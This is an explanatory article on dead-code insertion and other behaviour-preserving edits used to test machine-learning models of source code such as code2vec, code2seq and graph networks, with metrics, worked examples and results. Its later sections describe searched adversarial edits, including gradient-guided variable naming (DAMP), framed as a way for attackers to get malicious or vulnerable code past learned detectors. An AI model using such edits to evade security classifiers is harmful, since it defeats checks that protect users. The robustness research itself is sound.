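# Dead-code insertion and other trivial edits as robustness tests for machine-learning models of source code

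## What the edits are and how the test works

Machine-learning models of source code take all or part of a program and predict something about it, such as a function's name, whether the code contains a bug, or who wrote it. One way to test such a model is to edit the program so that its text changes but its behaviour does not, then run the model again. If the prediction is based on what the program does, it should stay the same. The edits can be very small, such as adding an unused variable, deleting one, or splitting a declaration across two lines. Researchers have published a growing number of these tests since 2020.

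The Java function below counts the even numbers in a list. Its second line declares a variable, `limit`, that the function never reads.

```java
int countEven(int[] values) {
    int limit = 100;
    int count = 0;
    for (int v : values) {
        if (v % 2 == 0) count++;
    }
    return count;
}
```

Here is the same function with one more unused variable, `label`:

```java
int countEven(int[] values) {
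    int limit = 100;
    String label = "done";
    int count = 0;
    for (int v : values) {
        if (v % 2 == 0) count++;
    }
    return count;
}
```

Removing the unused variable that was there from the start gives a shorter version:

```java
int countEven(int[] values) {
    int count = 0;
    for (int v : values) {
        if (v % 2 == 0) count++;
    }
    return count;
}
```

And this version separates the declaration of `count` from its first assignment:

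```java
int countEven(int[] values) {
    int limit = 100;
    int count;
    count = 0;
    for (int v : values) {
        if (v % 2 == 0) count++;
    }
    return count;
}
```

Given the list 2, 4, 5, 8, all four versions return 3. They agree on every other list too, so the changes are *semantics-preserving edits*, which are changes to a program's text that leave its behaviour the same on every input. Behaviour here means results. An extra variable may use slightly more time or memory, but researchers in this area don't count that. The last version is an example of a *declaration-style edit*, a term that also covers splitting `int a, b;` into two declarations or merging them again. *Trivial edit* covers dead-code insertion, the removal of unused variables and declaration-style edits, though some edits that look neutral turn out not to be.

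### Dead code, and why inserting it is easier than finding it

Dead code is code that has no effect on a program's result, either because nothing uses what it computes or because it never runs. *Unreachable-code & -procedure elimination*, a University of Cambridge compilers lecture, shows both kinds by adding the line `int z = x * y;` to a function that returns `x + y`. If the line comes before the return statement, the program computes a product that nothing uses. If it comes after, the line is unreachable. Recognising the unused product requires following the data to see whether the value is ever used, whereas unreachability depends on control flow, that is, on whether execution can get to the line.

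Sources define "dead code" differently. The MISRA C rules for safety-critical software use the term for operations that run but could be removed without changing what the program does, while the aviation standard DO-178C uses it for code that cannot run at all (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2022, *Coding Guidelines and Undecidability*). *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 45 studies, describes dead-code insertion as adding code that never executes, yet it includes unused variables, whose assignments normally do execute. The broad sense, covering both kinds of code, fits what experimenters do.

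No algorithm can find all the dead code in every program, because such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem. Bagnara and colleagues give the argument in C. Suppose a function `halts(P, I)` always reports correctly whether program P eventually stops on input I. One could then write a program that calls `halts` on its own text, loops forever if the reply is "it stops", and ends at once if the reply is "it does not stop". The reply is wrong either way, so `halts` cannot exist. Now take any program and place a marker statement at the point where it would finish. Execution reaches the marker exactly when the program stops, so a perfect detector of unreachable code could be used to build `halts`.

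Code that runs without effect is even harder to rule out than unreachable code. A set of whole-program test runs that together execute every statement proves that a program contains nothing unreachable. No comparable proof exists for removable code, because one would have to consider every combination of operations that might be deleted and show that each shortened program behaves differently from the original on some input. Bagnara and colleagues conclude that neither a tool nor a human reviewer can establish in general that a program contains nothing removable.

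Inserting dead code avoids these obstacles because whoever inserts it chooses it. Wrapping a block in `if (false)` is enough. Subtler conditions need only one fact that the person writing them knows and the analysis tool does not infer. *DCE-LLM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on automatic dead-code removal, collects 62 patterns for unreachable code, most of which compilers and programming editors both miss. One sets `b` to `a` rounded down and then places code under the condition `a < b`, which can never hold, but a tool must account for rounding to detect this.

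Removal falls somewhere between the two. An experimenter who wants to delete unused variables can miss some, but the ones deleted must really be unused. Compilers have a standard method for checking this, called liveness analysis, which determines whether any later statement might read a value before it is overwritten. *Mechanized semantics* (2010) gives the example of a program that sets x to 1, adds 1 to y, and then sets x to 2. The first assignment can be removed because nothing reads x before the second. If the analysis cannot rule out a later read, the code is kept, which can make a compiled program slightly slower or leave a tester with one fewer test case.

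Dead code is common in real programs. Chen and colleagues found it in more than 45% of the Java code in CodeNet, a large collection of submissions to programming-contest websites. The rate is probably lower in professional software, because contest entries don't go through code review.

### The tasks and the models

Most experiments use one of a few tasks. In *method naming*, the model predicts a function's hidden name from its body; for the function above, the right answer is `countEven`. In *clone detection*, the model judges whether two pieces of code do the same job, and in *defect detection*, whether a piece of code contains a bug. In *authorship attribution*, it identifies which of several programmers wrote a file. Asgari and colleagues found method naming and clone detection in 29% each of the studies they reviewed, authorship attribution in 18% and defect detection in 13.5%. In *output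 prediction*, which is not on their list, the model receives a function and an input and predicts what the function returns.

These tasks depend on a program's behaviour to different degrees. In output prediction, behaviour alone determines the answer. Authorship attribution is nearly the opposite, because a habit of writing `int a; a = 1;` is evidence about who wrote the code, and a model that responds to it is doing what the task requires. Method naming lies in between. Asgari and colleagues say that variable names are crucial to it, and advise choosing edits to suit the task.

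The models fall into four broad families, which differ in what they make of a stray line.

- *Syntax-tree models* work from the tree that a parser builds out of a program. The best known, which Uri Alon and colleagues introduced in *code2vec* (2018), collects paths that run through the tree from one leaf to another, learns how much weight to give each path, and combines them into a single vector from which it predicts a method name.
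- *Graph networks*, such as the gated graph neural network (GGNN), add links to the tree, for instance from a variable to the places that use its value, and pass information between neighbouring nodes for a fixed number of steps.
- *Pretrained transformers* such as CodeBERT read a program as a sequence of tokens; they first learn to fill in hidden tokens across a large body of code and English descriptions, and then receive further training on a single task.
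- *Large language models*, such as GPT-4, learn from text of every kind and take the task as a written instruction.

An extra declaration gives a syntax-tree model new leaves, and so new paths to weigh. A graph network gets new nodes, which send their own messages during a limited number of steps. The two transformer families get a longer sequence. Published studies have tested the older designs more often. Of the 45 studies in the review, 15 tested CodeBERT, 10 tested code2vec and only five tested a GPT-type model. The review's search for papers ended on 10 September 2024.

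### Metamorphic testing

A tester normally needs to know the right answer to check a program's output, but often nobody knows it, or finding it would take too much work. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way around it for ordinary software. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network whose links run both ways. If the network is large, it can be practically impossible to confirm that a reported distance of 34 is the shortest. But the tester can swap start and finish and run the program again. If the two distances differ, the tester knows the program has a bug without knowing the true distance.

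The procedure has changed little since, judging by the summary in *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026). The tester chooses a relation that must hold between outputs, runs the program on some source inputs, creates follow-up inputs from them, runs the program on those, and checks whether the relation holds.

For models of code, the source input is a program and the follow-up is an edited copy. The relation, as Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020) state it in *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models*, is that a model's outputs should not differ on semantically equivalent programs. They tested code2vec, its successor code2seq and a GGNN on method naming in Java, using six edits. One of the six, inserting an unused string declaration at a random place in the method, is a trivial edit in the sense used here.

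A model passes a metamorphic test if it gives the same wrong answer before and after an edit. It fails if its answer changes from `countEven` to `countEvenNumbers`, even though a programmer would accept either name. To reduce such failures, researchers in method naming often score the words in a name separately. If the true name is `computeResult`, the answer `compute` has a precision of 1, because its only word is correct, and a recall of 0.5, because it supplies one of the two words. Researchers usually combine precision and recall into their harmonic mean, the F1 score.

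The tester also has to choose between a *random edit*, picked without looking at the model's response, and a *searched edit*, picked because it changes that response, typically after many attempts. Asgari and colleagues describe several search methods. Some studies use a genetic algorithm to produce successive generations of edits, keeping those that most reduce the model's confidence. Others use the model's internals to compute how its error would vary with each token, then use the result to choose, say, the name of an unused variable.

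### Three measures that disagree

Write $f(m)$ for the model's answer on an original program $m$, $f(m')$ for its answer on an edited copy $m'$, and $y(m)$ for the correct answer, which is the same for both. The *prediction change rate* is the share of edited programs on which the answer differs from the original answer, right or wrong:

$$\text{prediction change rate} = \frac{\text{number of } m' \text{ with } f(m') \neq f(m)}{\text{number of } m'}$$

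The *attack success rate* starts from the programs that the model handled correctly, and gives the share of them for which a search finds at least one edit that makes the answer wrong:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{number of } m \text{ with } f(m) = y(m) \text{ and } f(m') \neq y(m) \text{ for some } m' \text{ tried}}{\text{number of } m \text{ with } f(m) = y(m)}$$

The *accuracy drop* is a plain subtraction:

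$$\text{accuracy drop} = \text{accuracy on originals} - \text{accuracy on edited copies}$$

Only the prediction change rate is metamorphic in the strict sense, because it alone does without the correct answers.

As an invented example, suppose a model gives an answer for each of ten programs. An experimenter makes one random edit to each program and records the new answers. Then, for each program the model originally got right, a search tries many edits, including the random one, to find one that makes the answer wrong.

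| Programs | Original answer | After one random edit | Does the search break it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | right | right | no |
| 3, 4 | right | right | yes |
| 5, 6 | right | wrong | yes |
| 7 | wrong | right | not tried |
| 8, 9 | wrong | wrong in a new way | not tried |
| 10 | wrong | same wrong answer | not tried |

The random edit changed the model's answer on programs 5 to 9, a prediction change rate of 50%. Accuracy fell from 6 out of 10 to 5 out of 10, a drop of 10 percentage points. The search made the model fail on four of the six programs it had originally got right, an attack success rate of 67%. The same model on the same ten programs can therefore look slightly less accurate, unstable half the time, or broken in most cases, depending on which figure is reported.

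The first two figures differ because the prediction change rate includes changes from one wrong answer to another, which don't affect accuracy, and because lucky corrections offset some of the new mistakes when accuracy is calculated. When Rabin and colleagues inserted an unused string into about 371,000 real Java methods, the code2vec model trained on their largest dataset changed its answer on 31% of them. It replaced one wrong name with another in 26.6% of all methods, went from right to wrong in 3.8%, and went from wrong to right in 0.9%. Accuracy therefore fell by about 3 percentage points, and the F1 score fell by less than 1.5 points, from 37.65 to 36.27. Across all their models and edits, Rabin and colleagues found no obvious correspondence between the prediction change rate and the loss of F1.

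The attack success rate also differs from the other two because it counts a success if any one of many attempted edits makes the model's correct answer wrong. If each edit independently had a 5% chance of doing so, one random edit per program would make 5% of the correct answers wrong, and twenty attempts per program would make $1 - 0.95^{20}$ of them wrong, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, and a search that follows the model's confidence does better than blind repetition, but an attack success rate still means little unless one knows how many edits the search tried.

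Studies are therefore hard to compare. Asgari and colleagues found more than 60 differently labelled measures in the 45 studies they reviewed. Some form of F1 appeared in 36% of the studies, accuracy in 29%, attack success rate in 27%, and prediction change rate in just under 7% (three studies).

### How common the edits are

Dead-code insertion is the second most common kind of edit in this field, after renaming variables and other identifiers. Asgari and colleagues found it in 29 of the 45 studies they reviewed (64.5%), compared with 86.5% for renaming. The category covers 27 distinct edits, including empty loops, unneeded library imports and added print statements, although print statements do change a program's output if they run. Dead-code insertion is popular partly because it works in almost any programming language and seldom breaks anything. The inserted code can also include text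 from a program with a different correct answer, which can help mislead the model. Asgari and colleagues warn that favoring convenient edits may leave deeper weaknesses unexamined.

Removal and declaration style are harder to count. The review puts them in a separate category, "trivial", which it found in 16 studies (36%). This category differs from trivial edits as defined above because it leaves out insertion and includes changes such as swapping the order of statements, turning `a > b` into `b < a`, and writing `a = a + b` for `a += b`. The review cites three studies for removing unused code, two for splitting or merging declarations, and two for separating a declaration from its first value. Some of these overlap, so there are five different studies in all. The citations may not be exhaustive, but clearly more studies cover insertion, so most of what researchers know about trivial edits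 is about insertion.

When a model changes its answer, researchers interpret the change in three ways. The first is that the model relies more on names and familiar layouts than on what the code computes. The second is that the model has a security weakness, because someone trying to get malicious code past a detector, for example, could look for an edit that produces the wrong answer they want. The third is that the edited program looks unlike the code the model learned from, and models of all sorts do worse on unfamiliar input. An author's vocabulary often shows which interpretation they have in mind. Rabin and colleagues, for instance, call their subject "generalizability" rather than "robustness" because they associate "robustness" with adversarial examples and with changes too small for a person to notice, whereas an extra line in a short function is easy to see.

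## The view that a changed answer shows reliance on surface text

When Uri Alon and colleagues introduced *code2vec*, they tested it on method naming partly because success would suggest that the model had captured what a method does. Researchers who edit programs treat a changed answer as evidence of the opposite, because a model that had captured what a method does should give the same answer after an edit that doesn't change the method's behaviour.

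In an early example from *Testing Neural Program Analyzers* (2019), Rabin, Wang and Alipour gave code2vec's online demo a short Java method that checks whether a number is prime, and the model predicted the name `isPrime`. When they rewrote the method's `for` loop as an equivalent `while` loop, the prediction changed to `skip`, and `isPrime` was no longer among the top five suggestions. In their larger 2020 study, Rabin and colleagues renamed one variable from `other` to `var0`, and code2vec's prediction changed from `compareTo` to `getCount`. They inferred that the model relies heavily on variable names.

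Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. The edit leaves the program's behaviour the same on every input.
2. The right answer to the task depends only on behaviour.
3. A model that had learned the task would base its answer on whatever the right answer depends on.

A model that relied only on a program's behaviour would give the same answer before and after the edit. The edit changes only the program's text, so if the answer changes, the model must be using something other than behaviour.

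An experimenter can keep behaviour the same by choosing edits carefully. The disputed premise is that the right answer depends only on behaviour. For method naming this is false as stated, because programmers give methods that do the same job different names, such as `size`, `length` or `getCount`, and tend to reuse words already in the code. In *Structured Neural Summarization*, Fernandes, Allamanis and Brockschmidt (2018) found that a model could copy 33% of the words in Java method names directly from the method's own code.

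Code2vec does use identifiers and keywords. When Alon and colleagues hid them from the trained model, leaving only the shapes of the syntax-tree paths, its F1 score fell from 58.4 to 12.3. When they hid the paths instead and left the words in place, the score was 40.6. Some of the drop is probably because the model never trained on incomplete input, but Alon and colleagues themselves list dependence on variable names as a limitation.

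Dead code allows a weaker premise, that the right name for a method does not depend on a variable the program never reads. This is much harder to reject. The programmer who wrote `countEven` would hardly have chosen another name because of a stray `String label = "done";`. But the conclusion is also weaker. A changed answer shows that an irrelevant line influenced the model, not that the model had learned nothing about behaviour, since it could combine good evidence about what a method does with some bad evidence from its text.

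### How one unused declaration reaches the output

In code2vec, the line `String label = "done";` adds three leaves to the syntax tree: the type, the name and the value. The model works with paths between pairs of leaves, so each new leaf adds a path to every existing leaf. Counting each pair once, a method with $n$ leaves has $n(n-1)/2$ paths, and three more leaves add $3n+3$. A method with 20 leaves would go from 190 paths to 253.

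The actual numbers are smaller because code2vec discards paths that are too long or too wide. A path's width is how many places apart its two branches are under the node where they meet. Inserting a statement between two existing ones moves them one place further apart, so the edit can also remove an old path that was just within the width limit.

Code2vec then turns each remaining path, together with the words at its two ends, into a vector $\tilde{c}_i$. It compares this with a learned attention vector $a$ to get a weight, and adds up the weighted vectors to get a single code vector $v$ for the whole method:

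$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(\tilde{c}_i \cdot a)}{\sum_j \exp(\tilde{c}_j \cdot a)}, \qquad v = \sum_i \alpha_i \tilde{c}_i$$

The weights always sum to 1, so whatever weight the new paths get comes out of the weight of the old ones. Suppose that no old path drops out, that the new paths receive a total weight of $\beta$, and that $u$ is their own weighted average. The new code vector is then

$$v' = (1-\beta)\,v + \beta\,u$$

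Each candidate name also has a vector, and the model predicts the name whose vector has the largest dot product with the code vector. Multiplying $v$ by $1-\beta$ shrinks the leading name's advantage over every other name by the same factor, which cannot change the prediction. The prediction changes only if the new paths also raise another name's dot product, relative to the leading name's, by more than the remaining lead.

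The following example uses invented numbers, two candidate names (`countEven` and `getCount`) and only three old paths. It treats all the new paths as one. "Strength" is $\exp(\tilde{c}_i \cdot a)$, and "lead" is how far a path favours `countEven` over `getCount`.

| Path | Strength | Lead for `countEven` | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `v` to `count` | 4 | +2 | 0.500 | 0.4 |
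| `count` to `0` | 3 | −1 | 0.375 | 0.3 |
| `values` to `v` | 1 | −1 | 0.125 | 0.1 |
| paths from the unused line | 2 | −3 | none | 0.2 |

Before the edit, the overall lead is $0.5 \times 2 - 0.375 - 0.125 = 0.5$, and the model answers `countEven` with a probability of 62%. Afterwards, the lead is $0.4 \times 2 - 0.3 - 0.1 - 0.2 \times 3 = -0.2$. The probability of `countEven` falls to 45%, and the answer becomes `getCount`. If the original lead had been above 0.75, the same unused line would not have changed the answer. An insertion of this kind therefore changes the answer mostly when the model was already close to undecided.

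Code2seq uses the same kind of paths but generates the name one word at a time, applying attention again for each word. If even one word differs, the answer counts as changed.

A graph network has no such fixed budget of attention. In the version that Fernandes and colleagues describe, which Rabin and colleagues adapted, every node $v$ holds a vector $h_v$. In each round, every node receives messages from its neighbours, adds them up, and combines the sum with its own vector:

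$$m_v = \sum_{u \to v} f_k(h_u), \qquad h_v^{\text{new}} = \text{GRU}(m_v, h_v)$$

Here $f_k$ is a learned function for links of type $k$, and GRU is a learned unit that blends the incoming sum with the old vector. Fernandes and colleagues ran eight rounds. The unused declaration has no data-flow links to later statements, because nothing reads `label`, but its nodes are still linked to the rest of the syntax tree and to neighbouring tokens. In the first round, these nodes add their messages to the sums of their neighbours. In the second round, the neighbours pass on vectors that the unused line has already altered, and the effect spreads further with each round.

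Rabin and colleagues suggest that, with a limited number of rounds of message passing, the network picks up the irrelevant line and misses something useful. They did not test this separately. The line's extra nodes can lengthen the chain of neighbouring tokens, so that some information no longer arrives in time. They also add to what each node must store in a vector of fixed size. They don't use up rounds that other nodes needed, because all nodes send their messages at once.

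Researchers call the loss of information in these vectors over-squashing. According to *On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications* (2020), gated graph networks, the kind used here, suffer from it less than two simpler designs. *Position* (2026) questions whether it matters much in practice, since reducing it brought no consistent gain in accuracy. Over-squashing may cause the changed answers, but nobody has shown that it does.

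### The size of the effect

Rabin and colleagues trained each of their three models separately on three collections of Java code, producing nine trained models. The smallest collection has 11 projects and about 700,000 methods, the middle one 1,000 projects and 4 million methods, and the largest 9,500 projects and 16 million methods. These totals include the test projects. The researchers inserted the unused string into almost every test method, about 767,000 of them. These edits were random, unlike those in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2019), which were found by search.

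The table gives the prediction change rate for this edit and the five others in the study, averaged over the three collections, weighted by the number of edited methods.

| Edit | code2vec | code2seq | GGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an unused string | 33.8% | 39.2% | 38.5% |
| Rename a variable | 44.9% | 48.5% | 33.4% |
| Swap two independent statements | 65.4% | 43.3% | 29.0% |
| Exchange `for` and `while` | 52.3% | 44.0% | 33.2% |
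| Replace `switch` with `if` | 38.4% | 32.8% | 44.8% |
| Reverse a true/false variable | 49.2% | 49.0% | 32.5% |

Of the six edits, inserting an unused string variable disrupts code2vec the least and code2seq the second least, after replacing `switch`. For the graph network, it is the second most disruptive. This is a little surprising, because a graph with data-flow links contains enough information to show that nothing uses the new variable.

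The largest number in the table results from how code2vec stores paths. It treats each path as a single unit, so a path from `a` to `b` and the same path from `b` to `a` are different entries. Swapping two statements reverses all the paths between them. Code2seq reads every path node by node in both directions, so swapping statements affects it much less.

The rows of the table are not strictly comparable because they cover different programs. An unused string can be added to nearly any method, even a short one. Swapping statements requires at least two independent statements in the same block, and only about 41,500 methods qualified. Methods with several places to edit also appear several times, so the renaming row contains about 1.8 million edited copies of some 520,000 methods. With code2vec and code2seq, edits to longer methods changed the model's answer more often, so the unused string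 probably appears milder partly because its row includes so many short methods.

Larger training sets seem to help the two syntax-tree models. Code2vec's rate for the unused string fell from 40.0% with the smallest collection to 35.8% with the middle one and 31.2% with the largest, and code2seq's fell from 45.6% to 40.3% and 37.4%. The graph network's rates showed no such trend, at 28.3%, 42.8% and 35.7%. Each collection came with its own test projects, and the smallest had only one, so differences between the test programs may explain some of the variation in these rates.

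### How many of the changes are lost correct answers

Inserting one useless line changed 34% to 39% of the models' predictions. Over the whole study, predictions that were wrong before the edit outnumbered correct ones by about 2.8 to 1 and changed far more often, so the overall change rate overstates the share of correct predictions that changed.

Rabin and colleagues report the types of change separately for each collection. Weighting those figures by the number of methods gives this breakdown for the unused string, as a share of all edited methods:

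| Before and after the edit | code2vec | code2seq | GGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, still right | 20.0% | 23.3% | 23.5% |
| Right, then wrong | 3.4% | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| Wrong, then right | 0.8% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Wrong, then a different wrong name | 29.6% | 32.1% | 35.6% |
| Wrong, then the same wrong name | 46.2% | 37.5% | 38.0% |

Correct answers lost therefore account for only about 10% of code2vec's changes, 14% of code2seq's and 4% of the graph network's.

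The edit made about 15% of code2vec's originally correct answers wrong, compared with 19% for code2seq and 6% for the graph network. Among the originally wrong answers, 40%, 47% and 49% changed, respectively. Which model looks best depends on the measure. Code2vec has the lowest prediction change rate, and the graph network's is about as high as code2seq's, but the graph network lost by far the smallest share of its correct answers.

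Code2vec's overall rate of changed answers fell by almost nine points between the smallest and largest training collections. The same split between right and wrong answers shows that only about half of this drop came from each kind becoming more stable. The other half came from the model trained on the largest collection giving more right answers, which seldom change.

Wrong answers may be so much less stable than correct ones because, as the attention arithmetic suggests, a model with no strong candidate gives the leading names similar scores, and a small change can reorder them. Rabin and colleagues mention another possibility, that the methods a model names correctly may be shorter and simpler. Under either explanation, a switch between two wrong names is weak evidence for the surface-text view. The switch shows that the text influenced the output, but the original wrong answer already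 gave reason to doubt that the model knew what the method did.

Some of the wrong names may have been nearly right, though. In an earlier version of the work, *Evaluation of Generalizability of Neural Program Analyzers under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Rabin and Alipour (2020) asked only that the output not differ "substantially". The later study omits that qualification.

The F1 score gives credit for individual words in a name, so it should show whether the new wrong names are worse than the old ones. Adding the unused string lowered the graph network's F1 score from 48.6 to 36.8 on the smallest collection, from 52.3 to 35.7 on the middle one, and from 55.2 to 36.1 on the largest. But the share of exactly correct names hardly changed, because the network gained almost as many correct answers as it lost.

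These two results are hard to reconcile. For both to be correct, about a third of the methods in the largest collection would have had to go from names that were more than half right to names with almost nothing right. That may have happened, or the two sets of scores may have been calculated differently. Code2seq's F1 score on the smallest collection, by contrast, rose by 3.3 points after the edit, even though the model lost more than twice as many exact answers as it gained. It seems safer to rely on the counts of right and wrong answers than on these F1 differences.

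An unchanged answer does not prove understanding either. Inserting a line leaves every informative variable name and familiar loop in place, so a model that relied entirely on those cues could easily pass the test. The results for code2vec seem to fit this pattern. Hiding the words in its input ruined its performance, while inserting an unused string affected it less than any other edit in the study. Dead-code insertion can show that irrelevant text changes a model's answer, but it is a poor way to measure how much the model depends on the names and patterns already in the code.

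### Labels based on the algorithm

The premise that the right answer depends only on behaviour fits some tasks much better than it fits method naming. Wang and Christodorescu (2019) built one such task in *COSET*, a year before the large Java study. They collected 84,165 programs that people had written to solve ten coding problems. Fourteen PhD students and exchange scholars sorted the programs into 38 classes according to how they work, such as bubble sort or insertion sort. Under their rules, they ignored local variables used for temporary storage, so a spare variable should not affect the right answer.

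Wang and Christodorescu trained four models to classify programs, then applied standard compiler optimisations and other rewrites to the test programs. Dead-code elimination, the reverse of dead-code insertion, changed 12.7% of the answers from a network with code2vec's design, 5.6% of a graph network's and 5.5% of TreeLSTM's. TreeLSTM builds a vector by working through the syntax tree. Loop unrolling, which writes out a loop's repetitions one after another, changed many more of the three models' answers, at 27.7%, 19.1% and 14.6% respectively.

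These rates are far below the 34% to 39% for method naming, but the better-fitting labels may not be the reason. A model that chooses among 38 classes has fewer other answers to switch to than one that can produce thousands of names. The models in this study were also right more often (the graph network was 75.2% accurate), and their training and test programs solved the same ten problems. Wang and Christodorescu do not report how many of the changed answers had been right, which is the most important distinction in the Java study.

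Their fourth model, DyPro, takes as input a record of how the values of variables change while a program runs, rather than the source code. Renaming variables changed none of its answers, but dead-code elimination changed 4.5% of them, probably because an assignment whose result is never used still runs and so appears in the record. A model can therefore follow the steps a program takes faithfully and still react to dead code that has no effect on the program's results. For DyPro, a changed answer does not show reliance on surface text.

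Wang and Christodorescu found clearer signs of reliance on surface text. All three models that read source code misclassified a chessboard-printing program because it used the variable `col` in its outer loop and `row` in its inner loop, while most programs in the collection did the reverse.

### Different kinds of dead code

*CoCoFuzzing* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2021) compared several kinds of dead code, whereas the Java study inserted only one. The researchers applied ten edits separately to 1,000 test programs for each of three models. The models were code2vec, code2seq and NeuralCodeSum, a transformer that reads a method as a sequence of tokens and writes an English summary of it. The scores below are F1 for code2vec and code2seq. For NeuralCodeSum they are BLEU, which measures how closely a text matches a reference.

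| Edit | code2vec | code2seq | NeuralCodeSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 71.2 | 40.8 |
| Unused variable | 45.3 | 68.2 | 8.6 |
| Duplicated assignment | 47.1 | 70.9 | 9.3 |
| Unreachable `if` | 44.7 | 60.6 | 6.0 |
| Unreachable `if`-`else` | 44.8 | 58.7 | 6.2 |
| Unreachable `switch` | 46.1 | 59.8 | 6.2 |
| Unreachable `for` | 43.8 | 64.7 | 7.2 |
| Unreachable `while` | 41.0 | 63.7 | 7.2 |
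| Renamed variable | 47.5 | 71.1 | 37.1 |

Adding an unused variable lowered the scores of the two syntax-tree models by between two and three points. Unreachable branches and loops lowered code2seq's score by between 6 and 13 points. This fits the account that new paths draw attention away from old ones, since a whole `if` statement adds more paths than a single declaration. Duplicating an assignment did almost no harm, presumably because the extra paths repeat existing ones.

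Wei and colleagues also combined edits. Their tool changes a program up to three times, each time trying all ten edits and keeping the one that activates the most previously inactive neurons in the model. This lowered code2vec's F1 score to 34.5, compared with 42.9 for three edits chosen at random. They stopped at three because the inserted code then made up about 30% of the program, close to an earlier estimate of the share of similar noise in real projects.

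NeuralCodeSum's results look different from the others. Its score fell sharply, and by nearly the same amount, after every edit that added tokens. Even rewriting `x = 1.0` as `x = 1.0 + 0 - 0` lowered it to 8.8, whereas renaming a variable, which adds no tokens, left it at 37.1. Wei and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's use of token order, which an insertion in the middle disturbs. If they are right, the content of the dead code hardly mattered. But a drop this large and uniform could also come from a difference in how the experiment prepared the edited programs for the model, and the published scores are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

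## The view that searched-for edits show a security weakness

Rabin and colleagues inserted their unused string without checking how the models responded, and code2vec lost about 15% of its correct answers. An attacker would have kept trying other lines on the remaining 85%. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who leaves a security hole in a program and edits the text around it until a detector labels the program "non-vulnerable". *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, by Noam Yefet, Uri Alon and Eran Yahav, describes a malware author who wants a "benign" label and a developer who wants a code-search engine to rank a particular library higher than it deserves.

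An attacker needs only one harmless-looking edit that works, so the average effect of such edits hardly matters to a defender. A model could correctly analyze the logic of nearly every program it receives and still be a poor malware filter if attackers could reliably find an exception with little computation.

The argument holds only if the attacker can learn something from the model's responses, the edit reaches the model without being noticed or removed, and the model's answer decides something and no other check would catch a mistake. Researchers have mostly studied how easily an attacker can find an edit that works. Several studies used method naming, where nobody gains much from a wrong answer, as a stand-in for malware or vulnerability detection.

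An attacker who can see the model's weights has *white-box* access, and one who can only submit programs and read the outputs has *black-box* access. Du and colleagues left white-box attacks out of their comparison because outsiders can usually reach a model only through a query interface. Yefet and colleagues, whose attack is white-box, argue that an attacker could train an imitation on the model's outputs and use it to develop the attack. Their results give this limited support, since they found no significant evidence that edits that fooled one model also fooled another trained on the same data.

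### Following the gradient to a name

Yefet and colleagues call their method DAMP, for Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs. DAMP keeps the model's weights fixed and computes how the model's error, the loss $J$, would change with the name of one variable in the program. Ordinary training computes how the loss would change with each weight, then adjusts the weights to reduce it.

For this, the name has to be something one can differentiate. DAMP represents it as a vector $\bar{v}$ with an entry for every name in the vocabulary, 1 for the current name and 0 for all the others. To push the model towards a particular wrong answer $y_{bad}$, the attacker computes

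$$v' = \bar{v} - \eta \, \nabla_{\bar{v}} J(\theta, c, y_{bad})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the fixed weights, $c$ for the program and $\eta$ for the size of the step. This is a *targeted* attack. If any wrong answer will do, the attacker moves away from the correct answer $y$ instead:

$$v' = \bar{v} + \eta \, \nabla_{\bar{v}} J(\theta, c, y)$$

Either way, $v'$ gives a score to every name, and the attacker picks the name with the highest.

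Code2vec uses a table to look up a vector $e_w$ for each name $w$. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector in the variable's position, the score for $w$ is the dot product $g \cdot e_w$. One backward pass is therefore enough to rank all the candidate names, which the code for *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* limits to 100,000 by default. The ranking is an estimate, because a gradient describes very small changes and replacing one name with another is a large change. So DAMP puts the new name into the program, runs the model and checks the answer. If the answer is still not the one the attacker wants, DAMP computes a new gradient and continues from there.

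Yefet and colleagues attacked with dead code by declaring an unused variable with a random name at the end of the method, then searching for a better name. Other positions worked about as well in preliminary tests. Against code2vec, they ran two rounds and followed the two best names in each, for a total of at most six names per method.

One of their examples is a Java method that sorts an array by swapping neighbouring elements. Code2vec named it `sort` with a probability of 98.54%. They chose `escape` as the target, and DAMP found that adding the line `int upperhexdigits;` made the model answer `escape` with a probability that rounds to 100%. The name probably works because methods that escape special characters often convert them to hexadecimal digits. The model also answered `escape` for a method that checks whether a collection contains an item, after DAMP renamed an existing variable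 to `upperhexdigits`. Adding `int introsorter = 0;` made the model answer `sort` for both a method that reverses an array and one that finds an item's position. But edits that fooled the model on more than one method were rare.

In the earlier `countEven` calculation, an unused line changed the answer only because the model gave two answers nearly equal probability. In the sorting example, the model gave its original answer a probability close to 1. The same formula, $v' = (1-\beta)v + \beta u$ (where $v$ is now the code vector), shows that the answer can still change if the new paths take most of the attention, so that $\beta$ is close to 1, and their average $u$ points strongly towards another answer. A random name will seldom meet both conditions. Yefet and colleagues did not report attention weights, but a search that follows the gradient should favour names that do.

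### Results for dead code and for renaming

Yefet and colleagues tested the attack on Java methods that code2vec had named correctly. They compared it with random names from the model's vocabulary, allowing as many per method as the search could try. The table shows the share of methods that the model still named correctly.

| Edit | Random names | Searched names |
|---|---|---|
| Insert an unused variable | 54.9% | 21.8% |
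| Rename an existing variable | 34.1% | 6.0% |

The success rate of up to 94% in the paper's abstract is for renaming. With dead code, the search succeeded on about 78% of methods, and random names succeeded on about 45%. Yefet and colleagues suggest that renaming is stronger because an existing variable usually appears in several places, so renaming it changes many of the paths, while an unused variable appears only once.

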